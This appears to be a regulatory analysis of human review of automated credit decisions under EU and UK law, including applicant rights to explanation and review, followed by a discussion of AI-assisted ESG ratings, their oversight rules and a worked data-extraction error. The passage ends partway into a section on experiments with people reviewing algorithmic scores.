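Reviewing every case makes most sense for mortgages and unusual loans, where there are few applications and a mistake is expensive. The underwriter can ask about a gap in employment or notice that a missed payment belongs to someone else. AESIA's guide warns that human involvement in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, and high-volume consumer lending is a good example. As applications increase, managers tend to cut the time per file before they hire more staff, until the underwriter is confirming scores she hasn't checked. The lender may also neglect monitoring because it expects its underwriters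 to notice a faulty model, although each of them sees too few cases to do so.

Reviewing only borderline cases focuses underwriters' time on the decisions that extra information is most likely to change. A payslip can easily get an applicant who scored 550 against a cut-off of 560 approved, but it will seldom do so for one with several unpaid debts.

If underwriters review only borderline scores, they can miss a serious data error that pushes someone far outside that range. Suppose they see every score from 540 to 580. A wrongly recorded missed payment that lowers an applicant's score from 590 to 550 brings his file to an underwriter. But if the bureau has recorded another person's court judgment against him, his score might fall to 430, and the software would refuse him without any review. Adding all refusals to the queue would bring these cases to an underwriter and protect the people with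 most to lose, but the queue would be much longer and full of files that the model judged correctly.

Nobody reviews the clear approvals under this arrangement, so an applicant with a good score can be approved for a loan they cannot afford. The underwriters' overrides will also mostly turn refusals into approvals. The lender should track how those loans perform, as Article 172 already requires for banks with their own capital models.

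Supervising the model as a whole suits small, fast loans, where reviewing each application may cost too much and one correction can help thousands of applicants. The decisions are still solely automated, so the EU and UK rules on such decisions apply. AESIA also expects stricter checks and governance where people are less able to oversee a system.

This arrangement often fails because the analysts watch averages. Suppose 200 of a lender's 10,000 applicants have recently moved to the country, and a change in the bureau's data raises the refusal rate in this group from 10% to 40%. The 60 extra refusals lift the overall rate from 20% to 20.6%. On a dashboard that shows only the overall rate, the change looks like ordinary variation.

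Even an analyst who sees the problem may be unable to do much about it. Suspending the model loses the lender business that day, while the harm from keeping it running is uncertain and falls on applicants. A lender can make suspension more likely by agreeing the limits beforehand, including limits for small groups, and by giving the decision to someone whose bonus does not depend on the volume of lending.

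## Answering an applicant who asks for a human review

Even with a well-supervised model, a lender will refuse some applicants who would have repaid. Its analysts will not notice most of these mistakes, so the applicant usually has to raise them.

Suppose Ana, who lives in Austria, applies online for a €5,000 loan to buy a used car. The lender's scorecard gives her 550 points against a cut-off of 560, and the software rejects her application within seconds. Her credit file shows a missed phone bill of €38 from May. Without that entry she would have scored 590.

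Four provisions could help an applicant like Ana. Article 22(3) of the GDPR and Article 22C of the UK GDPR give people rights after solely automated decisions. Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225*, 2023) gives similar rights to consumer loan applicants. Article 86 of the AI Act gives only a right to an explanation.

| | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive | AI Act | UK GDPR |
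|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Significant, solely automated decision | Creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing | Decision based on a high-risk system's output, with a significant adverse effect | Significant, solely automated decision |
| Notice | Lender discloses the automation | Lender reports the refusal without delay, discloses the automation and explains how to contest | Deployer discloses its use of the system | Lender gives information about the decision |
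| Explanation | Yes, through the right of access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Applicant's own account | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human review | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Time limit for a reply | One month | None in Article 18 | None in Article 86 | One month |

### A right to review after a human decision

Under the GDPR and the UK GDPR, a lender does not have to offer the applicant a review if an underwriter plays a real part in each decision. But the Directive gives the applicant a right to one when the creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". If an underwriter had read Ana's bank statements, looked at her score and refused her, she could still ask for an explanation, give her side and request a review. The European Parliament's summary of the Directive also describes the right as arising whenever the assessment involves automated processing.

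This covers nearly all modern consumer lending, because even an underwriter who only consults a bureau's score is using automated processing. The rule on refusal notices is worded slightly more narrowly. It requires the lender to disclose automation when the assessment "is based on" it, so a lender might argue that it need not disclose a score its underwriter merely took into account. That argument would make little difference, because the Directive separately requires that consumers know about their right to human intervention.

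Article 18 does not require a different person to carry out the review, but a lender should use one where it can, because the underwriter who refused the application is badly placed to find their own mistake.

Article 86 of the AI Act can also apply after a human decision if the decision relied on a high-risk system's output. But the law firm Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine* (2025) points out that it applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. The Directive already provides that right for most consumer loans. Article 86 will probably matter more for mortgages. If an underwriter consults an AI score and then refuses a mortgage, the applicant has no right to an explanation under the Directive, and none under Article 22 if the underwriter had a real role in the decision.

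Article 86 has two other limits. It covers decisions by deployers, and under the Commission's draft guidelines a lender that merely buys a score may not count as a deployer. It also applies only to high-risk systems, and the duties for high-risk credit scoring start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so its start date may differ, and a lender should check it in the consolidated text.

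### Loans and countries outside the Directive

The European Parliament and Council left several kinds of loan out of the Directive. The main ones are:

- mortgages and other loans to buy land or buildings;
- loans above €100,000, unless they are unsecured and pay for home renovation;
- cheap or interest-free loans from an employer to its staff;
- loans from a pawnbroker, where the borrower can lose only the pawned item;
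- interest-free deferred payment that a shop offers without a third party, if the customer pays within 50 days, or 14 days for large online shops;
- agreements that already existed on 20 November 2026.

The Directive covers loans below €200 and third-party "buy now, pay later" credit, even when that credit is interest-free. Member states may exclude some credit unions' loans and rescheduling agreements for borrowers in difficulty from Article 18. An applicant for a loan outside the Directive can still request a human review under the GDPR if the refusal was solely automated.

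The applicant's country also matters, because a directive binds member states and people generally cannot enforce it against a private lender until national law transposes it. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass their laws, which were to apply a year later. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for failing to report full transposition. On 1 October it sent 16 of them a second warning and gave them two months to comply, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026). The 16 were Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Spain.

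Some of the countries listed as not having reported complete transposition by October were close to finishing. Malta's regulations were due to take effect on 20 November, according to the *User Guidelines Transposition of the Consumer Credit Directive II CCD II* (2026) from the MFSA, its financial regulator. A Dutch implementing decree contains the right to human intervention, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff explains in *Implementation decree CCD II and consultation on the Commission rules for consumer credit*. In Spain, the new guarantees for borrowers were not yet in force in early October, as Qué! reported in *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026).

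Ana is better placed. Austria transposed the Directive through its Consumer Credit Act 2026, according to the retail association Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026).

### The refusal and the request

The lender must tell Ana without delay that it has rejected her application. It must also tell her that the assessment was automated, that she has a right to human assessment and how she can contest the decision. Where relevant, it must refer her to a debt advice service.

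Ana does not have to cite a legal provision when she replies. If she writes "this is wrong, please look again", the lender should treat her email as both a request for human intervention and a challenge to the decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another chapter of its draft guidance, notes that people may in practice use their rights to make representations, obtain intervention and contest a decision together.

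If Ana lived in Leeds, the lender would have to act on her request without undue delay and within a month. The lender could take two more months if her request was complex, but would have to tell her why within the first month. The GDPR sets the same limits. A month is a long time for someone who wants a particular used car, so a lender that takes reviews seriously would aim to respond within a few days.

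### Dun & Bradstreet and the refused phone contract

Ana needs to know why the lender refused her before she can say what it got wrong. The leading case on what she can demand under the GDPR is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. The Consumer Credit Directive would probably not help someone in CK's position even now, because paying in instalments for a continuing service does not count as credit.

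CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to explain the logic behind its assessment. The bureau went to court, arguing that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK nothing about its method except that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing, even though the operator had refused her for poor credit standing.

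The bureau gave CK no further information after losing, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment because it thought the bureau had already done enough. CK then sued the city. An expert appointed by the Vienna Administrative Court said the bureau should disclose at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the bureau to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

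The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the right of access includes a right to an explanation of an automated decision. A bureau or lender must explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that the person can understand which of their data the firm used. The Court tied this right to Article 22(3), reasoning that people cannot properly contest a decision whose reasons they do not understand.

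Neither a bare formula nor a detailed account of every calculation meets this test, because the first is not intelligible to the applicant and the second is not concise. If Ana's lender sent her its scaling formula, 480 + 20 × log₂(odds), she would learn nothing she could dispute. But a lender cannot refuse to explain a model on the ground that it is too complex.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, highlights one way to meet the test, which is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. One sentence would do this for Ana: without the missed payment in May, she would have scored 590 and passed.

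Such a statement can be true and still mislead. The lender might tell Ana only that she would have passed if she had lived longer at her address, and leave out the missed payment, which would give her nothing to correct. The Court's insistence on the principles "actually applied" is a good argument against selective explanations, although the Court did not discuss this example.

Ana also cannot easily check whether an explanation is accurate. The Court did not require the bureau to give CK the expert's list of other people's scores. It pointed out that CK could use her right to see her own data, which is separate from the right to an explanation, to obtain the profile the operator had actually received. The bureau would also have to explain why that profile differed from the result it had sent her. An applicant should therefore ask for the data, the score the lender used and the explanation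 in the same request.

### How trade secrets are weighed

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a firm's trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A firm that considers information secret has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interest against the applicant's and decides how much of it, if any, the applicant may see.

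This is a sensible compromise. A bureau has good reason to keep its exact weights from competitors, and Ana can contest her refusal without knowing them. But the firm makes the first decision about what to withhold, and the applicant then has to persuade an authority to intervene. Few people would persist as long as CK did over a phone contract. She was still trying to enforce her 2019 judgment more than five years later, when the Court of Justice returned the case to Vienna.

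UK courts may take the judgment into account but need not follow it. The ICO's draft leads to a similar result for loan applicants. The lender must give applicants information about the decision in their own case and cannot just repeat its privacy notice. In the ICO's loan example, a person might need to know what data the lender processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors the system identified. The lender should also disclose whether another firm's data influenced the decision.

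### The Hamburg fine

The Hamburg data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not adequately explaining its decisions to rejected credit card applicants who asked for the reasons. According to Clyde & Co, the company's algorithms had rejected the applicants despite their good creditworthiness, and no person took part. Its inadequate explanation breached its duties to provide information and access.

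The authority treated the company's cooperation as a significant mitigating factor. The fine did not concern the automation itself, so a lender with a valid exception under Article 22 can still face a large penalty if its customer service staff answer questions with standard paragraphs.

### What a reviewer can do with the same data

After the explanation, Ana can give her own account, and someone at the lender has to reassess her. How much that person can do depends on the information they can see.

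A reviewer who sees only Ana's score cannot reassess the decision. She can only confirm that 550 is below the cut-off of 560, which the software has already done. If she also sees the application form and credit file, she can carry out a real but limited review and find some mistakes. She might notice that the file lists the same phone bill twice, or that it belongs to someone with a different date of birth. She can also see that one small bill accounts for all 10 points by which Ana missed the cut-off.

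But a false entry from the phone company would also be in the reviewer's copy of the file, so she needs outside information to find it. The ICO's draft addresses this by calling for the reviewer to have all the original data and also to consider any further evidence from the applicant.

The Directive's creditworthiness rules have a similar effect. Lenders must use relevant and accurate information about income and expenses, and must verify it, if necessary against independent documents. They must not base an assessment solely on credit history. A reviewer who looks only at the bureau file therefore cannot carry out a proper assessment under the Directive, however long she spends on it.

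The most useful new information is evidence that an input was wrong, such as a letter from the phone company. Evidence of a change also helps, for example if Ana started a permanent job last month or repaid a debt that the bureau still lists. The reviewer also needs to know which applicants the model scores inaccurately, or she may trust the score most when it is least reliable.

The reviewer should give less weight to facts that the score already reflects. If Ana mentions that she has lived at the same address for four years, the reviewer should know that the scorecard has already given her 25 points for that, because counting it again would make the assessment worse. The reviewer should also check what Ana says, since otherwise the loans would go to the applicants who write the most persuasive emails.

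Health makes this harder. Suppose Ana really had missed the payment, because she was in hospital. That matters because it suggests the problem was temporary, but the Directive bars lenders from using health data, or any other special category data, to assess creditworthiness. The reviewer can avoid most of the problem by asking for proof that Ana's income has recovered, without asking why it fell. The reviewer may still be unable to give full weight to the explanation Ana most wants considered.

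### Two replies to Ana

Ana obtains her credit file, finds the missed payment and writes to the lender. She says she never owed the €38 and attaches a letter in which the phone company admits a billing error. She also sends three payslips and her recent bank statements. A poor lender might reply like this:

> Thank you for your request. We assess applications with automated systems that use many factors, including payment history. A colleague has reviewed your application and confirmed our decision. We cannot give further details because our scoring model is a trade secret.

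This reply is inadequate, even if everything in it is true. It doesn't tell Ana which of her data mattered or what would have changed the result. The lender uses trade secrecy as a blanket excuse, which the Court of Justice ruled out. The reply also doesn't mention her letter from the phone company, so she has no reason to believe anybody read it. If the colleague did review the application carefully, the lender would need some other record to prove it.

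A better lender would have explained the score when it refused her. After the review it could write:

> Our software refused your application because you scored 550 points and we require 560. It used your application form and the past 12 months of your credit file. The missed phone bill in May lowered your score by 40 points. I have read the phone company's letter and called the company to confirm it, so I have disregarded the missed payment, which brings your score to 590. I also checked your payslips and bank statements. Your monthly income of €2,300 covers your living costs and existing debts of €1,650 and the new repayment of €159, leaving €491. I have approved your loan. Your credit file still shows the missed payment. I suggest asking the phone company to correct it, because other lenders will see it.

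This reply takes perhaps half an hour to research and write. It reveals only the one item that decided Ana's case, not the scorecard. The last paragraph matters because the review corrected one lender's decision but not the source of the mistake.

A reply can be adequate without approving the loan. If the phone company had insisted that Ana owed the money, the reviewer could have upheld the refusal, but she would have needed to tell Ana that she had asked the company, what it had answered, and what evidence would change the decision.

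### The outcome and a complaint

None of the four provisions entitles an applicant to a loan. Under the Directive, the lender may lend only if its assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay as agreed, so a reviewer cannot approve Ana out of sympathy. After signing the agreement, the lender cannot cancel it or worsen its terms because its own assessment was faulty, unless Ana knowingly withheld or falsified information. A reviewer therefore has good reason to check documents before approving a loan.

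Besides recording each review, the lender should look at the results of all its reviews together. The ICO's draft warns that if reviewers regularly change decisions after a challenge, the system itself may have a problem. For example, if ten people successfully dispute bills from the same phone company, the lender could look for other applicants who never complained but were refused because of that company's reports.

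If the lender does not give Ana a proper answer, she can complain to the Austrian data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation for any damage. The Directive also provides for out-of-court dispute resolution, which is likely to be quicker. Complaints under the AI Act will go to the authorities that enforce it. In the UK, she could complain to the Information Commission about the handling of her data, or complain about the lender to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers.

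A complaint to a regulator may achieve little for an individual applicant. In June 2026, critics accused the UK data regulator of ignoring thousands of complaints, compared its new way of sorting them to a "digital bin" and threatened legal action, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). Even a regulator that acted on every complaint would seldom decide one before the seller of Ana's car found another buyer, so the lender's own review is the only timely remedy for most applicants.

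## Overseeing an automated ESG rating

A company that thinks its ESG rating is wrong has no right to a human review like Ana's. It can point out factual errors and complain to the rating firm, but otherwise it depends on the firm's own checks. EU law has regulated those checks since July 2026, and UK rules will follow in June 2028. The EU rules cover the firm's methods, controls and records but let the firm decide the grade.

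### Where raters use AI

ESG raters use AI mostly to collect data, before they assign a grade. A large rater covers thousands of companies, and each may publish hundreds of pages a year. A language model can find the relevant table in a report, pick out the figure, unit and year, and write them to a database. MSCI, one of the largest raters, has said it combines machine learning and language-processing software with a team of more than 200 analysts.

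Raters also use AI to search the news. RepRisk, a Swiss firm that rates companies on reported incidents such as spills and labour disputes, has described software that screens more than 100,000 public sources a day in over 20 languages. Its analysts then judge how severe each incident is, how far the news has spread and whether it is new. A formula turns their judgements into a score.

When a company does not disclose a figure, a model may estimate it. S&P Global's ESG score methodology uses statistical modelling to fill in answers that companies have not given. Clarity AI, a sustainability data firm, has described models that estimate missing emissions, and others that compare figures from several suppliers and flag any that look wrong. Both firms published these descriptions before the EU's disclosure duty began, so the details may have changed.

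An analyst can check an extracted figure against the page it came from. News screening is harder to check because the analyst never sees articles the software missed. To find them, someone has to search independently for news about a sample of companies.

An estimated emissions figure has no source page to check it against. The rater can test its estimation model by hiding the emissions of companies that disclosed them and comparing the model's estimates with the disclosed figures. Even a good result may make the model look more accurate than it is, since companies that don't disclose their emissions may pollute more than similar companies that do.

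### The people and controls that EU law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), the ESG Ratings Regulation, requires a rater to have a permanent, independent and effective oversight function that covers every aspect of its ratings. The function must have enough resources and expertise, access to all the information it needs, and direct access to the board. "Every aspect" must include any AI tool the rater uses to extract data, so someone in the function has to be able to judge how often the tool makes mistakes.

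The rater must use methodologies that are rigorous, systematic, independent and capable of justification. It must review them on an ongoing basis and at least once a year, and must separately evaluate its systems and procedures every year. A yearly evaluation is infrequent for a rater that replaces its language model every few months. A new version can be better at reading tables but worse at reading footnotes, so a careful rater would test each version on the same set of documents before adopting it.

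Staff who are directly involved in ratings need suitable training, knowledge and experience. This includes people who work on purely algorithmic scores, so a rater can't avoid the duty by automating its analysts' work. To keep reviewers independent, the Regulation bars them from negotiating fees with rated companies or trading the securities of companies they rate, and their pay must not create conflicts of interest.

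A rater must keep records for at least five years that make it possible to "replicate and fully understand" how it determined a rating. If a language model produced the inputs, keeping only the final database would not be enough, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. It would make sense for the rater to also save the source document, the model's version and instructions, the extracted value and any correction an analyst made.

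ESG raters may outsource work but remain fully responsible for it, so a rater can't answer a complaint about a wrong figure by blaming the AI vendor that extracted it. The rater must keep enough expertise to supervise the vendor, act if the vendor performs badly, and be able to end the contract.

Users and rated companies can complain about the data, the way the rater applied its methodology, or whether the rating is representative of the company. Someone who did not work on the rating must investigate the complaint, and the rater must report the outcome within a reasonable time. Other stakeholders, such as a charity that works near a company's mine, can raise "reasoned concerns" if they give their names. Raters, except small ones, must try to reply within 30 working days.

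Many of these duties do not yet apply to small raters based in the EU. For up to three years after they register, they can use a temporary regime that omits the oversight function, the duties on records and complaints, and the specific duty on data quality. They must still use sound methodologies and make the required disclosures. After that, a small rater can still ask its supervisor to exempt it from the oversight function and the yearly methodology review. Small firms may gain the most from replacing analysts with a language model, so the exemptions weaken controls at the firms that might automate the most.

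### Whether a person must approve each rating

Article 26(2) of the ESG Ratings Regulation requires internal controls that include "internal approval by management before the distribution of the ESG rating". But the Regulation does not require the approving manager to read the company's report, check the data or spend a minimum time on the decision. It also does not require an analyst to take part in each rating.

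The Regulation allows ESG ratings without analysts. Its definition of an ESG rating covers both an "ESG opinion", in which an analyst is directly involved, and an "ESG score", which comes from a statistical or algorithmic model without substantial further input from an analyst.

It is less clear whether a manager may approve 3,000 scores at once. Article 26(2) refers to "the ESG rating" in the singular, and raters must record who approved each one, which suggests individual approval. However, the recording duty applies only "where applicable", and Article 26 is mainly about conflicts of interest among employees. A manager can probably approve a batch if she has some basis for doing so, such as a list of the ratings that changed most and the reasons. Sending out scores without management approval would be hard to defend on any reading.

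The approval duty is therefore much weaker than the oversight and review rules for credit scores. A manager who approved 3,000 ratings with one click might comply with Article 26(2), although the rater would still have to show that its other controls worked.

The Regulation also allows raters to alter their ratings only in accordance with their published methodologies. An analyst can correct a wrong input, or use her judgement where the methodology provides for it, but she cannot raise a grade just because it seems too harsh. An underwriter usually has more freedom to depart from a credit score. The restriction on raters protects ratings from pressure by rated companies, but an analyst who spots a flaw in the methodology has to get the methodology changed.

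### What raters must disclose about AI

A rater that uses AI to collect data or produce ratings must disclose this on its website, along with the current limitations and risks of doing so. Its users and the companies it rates are entitled to further information, including an explanation of the AI methodology, what data quality controls the rater uses, how often it runs them and how it fixes problems. Raters need not reveal trade secrets.

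*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/871* (European Commission, 2026) specifies the contents of many disclosures but adds no detail to the public disclosure on AI, which its list of disclosure items marks "N/A". A rater might therefore satisfy the letter of the duty, while telling an investor almost nothing, by publishing two sentences saying that it uses language models to collect data and that such models sometimes make mistakes.

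Other parts of the delegated regulation are more useful. Raters must describe possible shortcomings in their statistical or algorithmic models to users and rated companies, whether or not the models count as AI. They must also publish their measures for ensuring data quality and explain the limits of their estimates and assumptions. If they revise data, they must explain how they keep the revisions accurate and consistent.

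A helpful AI disclosure would give figures, such as what share of a rater's data points a model extracts and how many errors analysts found in the last random sample. It could also explain which languages or document types cause most of the errors, and when a person checks an extracted data point before it affects a rating. An investor could then decide which ratings to verify herself. Neither the ESG Ratings Regulation nor the delegated regulation requires these figures, but a user could ask for them when negotiating a subscription.

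### How ESMA supervises raters

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) authorises and supervises ESG raters. Established raters could keep operating if they notified ESMA by 2 August 2026 and applied for authorisation by early November. ESMA has 25 working days to check whether an application is complete, then 90 to decide, or 120 in some cases, such as when the rater plans to outsource work. A rater that applied at the deadline may therefore wait until April 2027 or later for a decision. Many users probably rely on raters whose controls ESMA has not yet approved.

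Several more delegated regulations fill in the details:

- Regulation 2026/872 covers the separation of ratings from a rater's other business. The Official Journal published it and the disclosure rules on 28 July, but both applied from 2 July, as A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026) explains.
- Regulation 2026/1119 lists what an application must contain, including information about senior managers and governance, according to Regulation Tomorrow.
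- Regulations 2026/904 and 2026/910 cover ESMA's procedure for fines and the fees it charges, as A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on fees and fines for ESG rating providers* (2026) reports.

ESMA can demand records, question staff and inspect a rater's offices, without warning if necessary. It can stop a rater from distributing ratings until a breach ends, or withdraw its authorisation. Fines can reach 10% of annual net turnover and must at least equal any profit from the breach. For a rater with a turnover of €40 million, the usual maximum would be €4 million. ESMA can also impose a daily penalty for up to six months to force a rater to comply. For this firm, the daily penalty would be about €3,300.

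Article 28 forbids ESMA, the Commission and national authorities from interfering with the content of ratings or methodologies. ESMA could penalise a rater for having no proper check on extracted data, but it could not order the rater to give a company a B instead of an A, or to put more weight on emissions. This protects raters from governments that might want better grades for their national champions, but it means ESMA has to judge the quality of ratings by the quality of the process behind them. The Commission must evaluate by January 2029 whether the Regulation, including this principle, has made ratings more reliable.

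### What the UK has decided

The FCA published its final rules on 3 November 2026 (Professional Adviser, *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time*, 2026). Raters will have to follow the baseline rules for FCA-authorised firms and rules specific to ESG ratings. The FCA's summary of the final regime confirms this structure but does not set out the detailed rules on AI, records, outsourcing or correcting errors, which raters need to check in the Handbook text accompanying the policy statement.

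In its consultation, *ESG (Environmental, Social, Governance) ratings* (2025), the FCA proposed that raters disclose how they use AI, keep records sufficient to reproduce a rating, control any steps they outsource, and give rated companies a way to correct factual errors. These proposals are a reasonable basis for planning, but a rater should not treat them as final rules. The FCA does not mention a duty for a person to approve individual ratings in its summary, so a rater should check the Handbook for one before designing its approval process.

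Under the UK proposal, companies could correct factual errors both before and after a rating is issued, according to the law firm Foot Anstey's *FCA consultation for the regulation of ESG ratings*. This went further than the EU rule, which requires a rater to notify a company only before its first rating. Clifford Chance's *UK FCA consults on rules for ESG rating providers* (2025) also lists proposed rules on quality control, advance notice and free access to source data.

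The FCA's baseline rules may matter as much as those tailored to ESG raters. The law firm CMS notes that the FCA proposed to apply its senior managers regime to raters. Under that regime, a named individual could have to answer for a faulty extraction tool. The EU's ESG Ratings Regulation requires the oversight function to have access to the board but does not create the same kind of personal accountability.

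| | EU rules in force | UK proposals of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for controls | Independent oversight function with access to the board | FCA governance rules and senior managers regime |
| AI | Disclose use, limitations and risks; explain the method to users and rated companies | Disclose how the rater uses AI |
| Records | Five years, sufficient to replicate a rating | Sufficient to reproduce a rating |
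| Outsourced steps | Rater remains fully responsible | Rater keeps control |
| Factual errors | Notice two working days before the first rating; complaints afterwards | Correction before and after a rating is issued |
| Complaints | Independent internal investigation | Complaints procedure, without access to the Financial Ombudsman Service |
| Supervisor | ESMA | FCA |

*FCA consults on its proposed approach to ESG ratings regulation* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025) describes the FCA's proposal to exclude complaints about ESG ratings from the Ombudsman's remit. The exclusion makes sense because most complainants would be companies and professional investors, but it would leave a small rated company with no cheap alternative to court if the rater rejects its complaint.

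A&O Shearman's *ESG ratings providers FCA consultation paper* warns that slightly different rules in each jurisdiction are far from ideal for international firms. The EU and UK rules seem to overlap enough on AI oversight for a rater to run one system for both. The rater could keep the same extraction records for both supervisors, make a UK senior manager accountable for those records, and extend the UK's more generous error correction to EU companies if the final UK rules keep it.

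### A thousandfold error in one cell

To see how these controls would work, suppose a cement maker has annual revenue of €2 billion and emits 1.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Its sustainability report gives its emissions as 1,200 in a table headed "thousand tonnes". The language model copies the number but misses the heading, so the rater's database lists emissions of 1,200 tonnes.

The rater then divides emissions by revenue in millions of euros to get the company's emissions intensity:

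- correct: 1,200,000 ÷ 2,000 = 600 tonnes per €1 million;
- as extracted: 1,200 ÷ 2,000 = 0.6 tonnes per €1 million.

The false intensity figure makes the cement maker look cleaner than many software firms. In the invented rating from the start of this report, a company with 40 points for emissions got a total of 57 and a B. If the false figure raises its emissions score to 98, the total becomes 86, which is above the top of the A range, even though every later step in the calculation is correct.

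| Control | Could it catch the error? | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with last year | Yes, emissions appear to fall by 99.9% | The company is new to the rater, or last year's figure has the same error |
| Comparison with similar companies | Yes, other cement makers have intensities in the hundreds | The company is in an industry where 0.6 is normal |
| Analyst checks the source | Yes, if she sees the table's heading | Her screen shows only the cell, and 1,200 matches 1,200 |
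| Random sample of data points | Only if the sample includes this figure | Most of the time, for any single error |
| Notice to the company | Yes, if the company asks for the data and reports the error | The company already has a rating, or keeps quiet |
| Management approval | Only if the manager sees a list of unusual results | She sees only the final grades |
| Records | No, but they show later how the error happened | Nobody suspects a problem |

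The two automatic comparisons are the best first defence because they take little effort to run and cover every company. A rater could program its software to hold any rating in which a major input has changed more than tenfold until an analyst has opened the source page. The ESG Ratings Regulation requires "all necessary measures" to ensure that data is of sufficient quality. It does not prescribe this check, but a rater that accepted a 99.9% fall in emissions without verifying it would have difficulty showing that it had taken those measures.

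These comparisons would miss a smaller mistake. If the model had read the wrong column and copied last year's 1.1 million tonnes, the intensity would be 550 instead of 600. That figure looks plausible, so only someone who compared it with the report would notice the error. The analyst's screen needs to show the whole table, including its heading, years and footnotes, or she may confirm the model's mistake without realising it.

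Random samples can help the rater find recurring errors. If 1 in 200 of its data points is wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 78% chance of containing at least one error. The sample probably won't include the cement maker's emissions, but it may reveal that the model often ignores table headings. The rater can then search for every figure taken from a table that lists values in thousands.

The company is the least reliable of these safeguards in this case, even though its staff would recognise the error at once. They have little reason to ask for the data behind a flattering grade, and even less to dispute it. Companies will mostly report the errors that hurt them. A rater that relied on companies to find its mistakes would correct the ratings that were too low but leave many that were too high, so its ratings would drift upwards.

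### Why nobody can check the grade in the same way

The analyst can prove that 0.6 is wrong because the company's report contains the right number. She has no similar source for checking the final grade, and later defaults can't show whether it was right.

An analyst who checks an automated ESG rating against those of other raters will often find that they disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six major raters gave to 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two raters' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking and spacing. Credit ratings from the large agencies typically correlate above 0.9.

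To find out why, the three researchers sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 common categories and divided the disagreement into three parts. Differences in scope, where one rater considers a topic that another leaves out, explained 38%. Differences in weight, or how much each topic counts, explained 6%. The remaining 56% came from differences in measurement, where raters assess the same topic with different indicators. For example, one rater might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by the number of labour lawsuits against it.

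Raters reply that they measure different things by design. One rating may estimate how much climate policy could cost a company's shareholders, while another assesses the harm the company does to the climate. A cement maker that has passed its carbon costs on to customers could do well on the first and badly on the second, and both ratings could be right. EU lawmakers accepted this argument in a recital to the ESG Ratings Regulation, which states that diverse methodologies meet users' varied needs and promote competition. Raters must disclose whether they assess risks, impacts or both.

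The reply is convincing for scope and weight, which are choices about what matters, but only partly convincing for measurement. Staff turnover and lawsuits are both reasonable signs of how a company treats its workers, but an investor who buys a score for "labour practices" may not realise which one it is based on. The raters also disagreed about plain facts. Their assessments of whether the same person chaired the board and ran the company had an average correlation of only about 0.6. Different definitions or dates may explain part of the disagreement, but some raters probably recorded the facts wrongly.

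Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a "rater effect", in which a rater that viewed a company favourably overall tended to give it better marks in individual categories. This is a reason to automate some of the scoring, since a formula isn't affected by an overall impression of the company. It is also a reason to hide the grade from analysts until they have checked the data, as a lender might hide a credit score from its underwriters.

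Whether raters agree or disagree is therefore weak evidence of whether any one of them has made a mistake. If several raters bought emissions data from the same AI vendor, they could all report the same wrong figure of 0.6.

The analyst can still check the grade against the rater's methodology. If the published scale converts an intensity of 600 into 40 points, she can confirm that the cement maker received 40. If she thinks that intensity deserves only 30, she has to persuade the people responsible for the methodology, and any change would apply to every company they rate on that scale.

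## What experiments show about people reviewing algorithmic scores

An underwriter who reviews a credit score is judging a prediction and won't know for months whether it was right, whereas an ESG analyst can check an emissions figure against its source. The rules on credit scoring still expect underwriters to catch some of the model's mistakes, and researchers have tested whether people in that position do. Some reviewers did no better than chance, while others reduced defaults. The successful ones usually had information that the model lacked.

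### Bankers who ignored good advice

The experiment closest to EU lending comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy in summer 2023, about half from banking and half from human resources.

The bankers chose borrowers from 528 members of the public who had already played a game. Each player received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points, and then decided how much to pay back. On average they paid back 108. Each banker saw 12 pairs of players and picked one from each pair, knowing only their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The researchers paid each banker according to what one of their chosen players had paid back.

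A third of the participants chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics.

| Average repayment on a loan of 100 points | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
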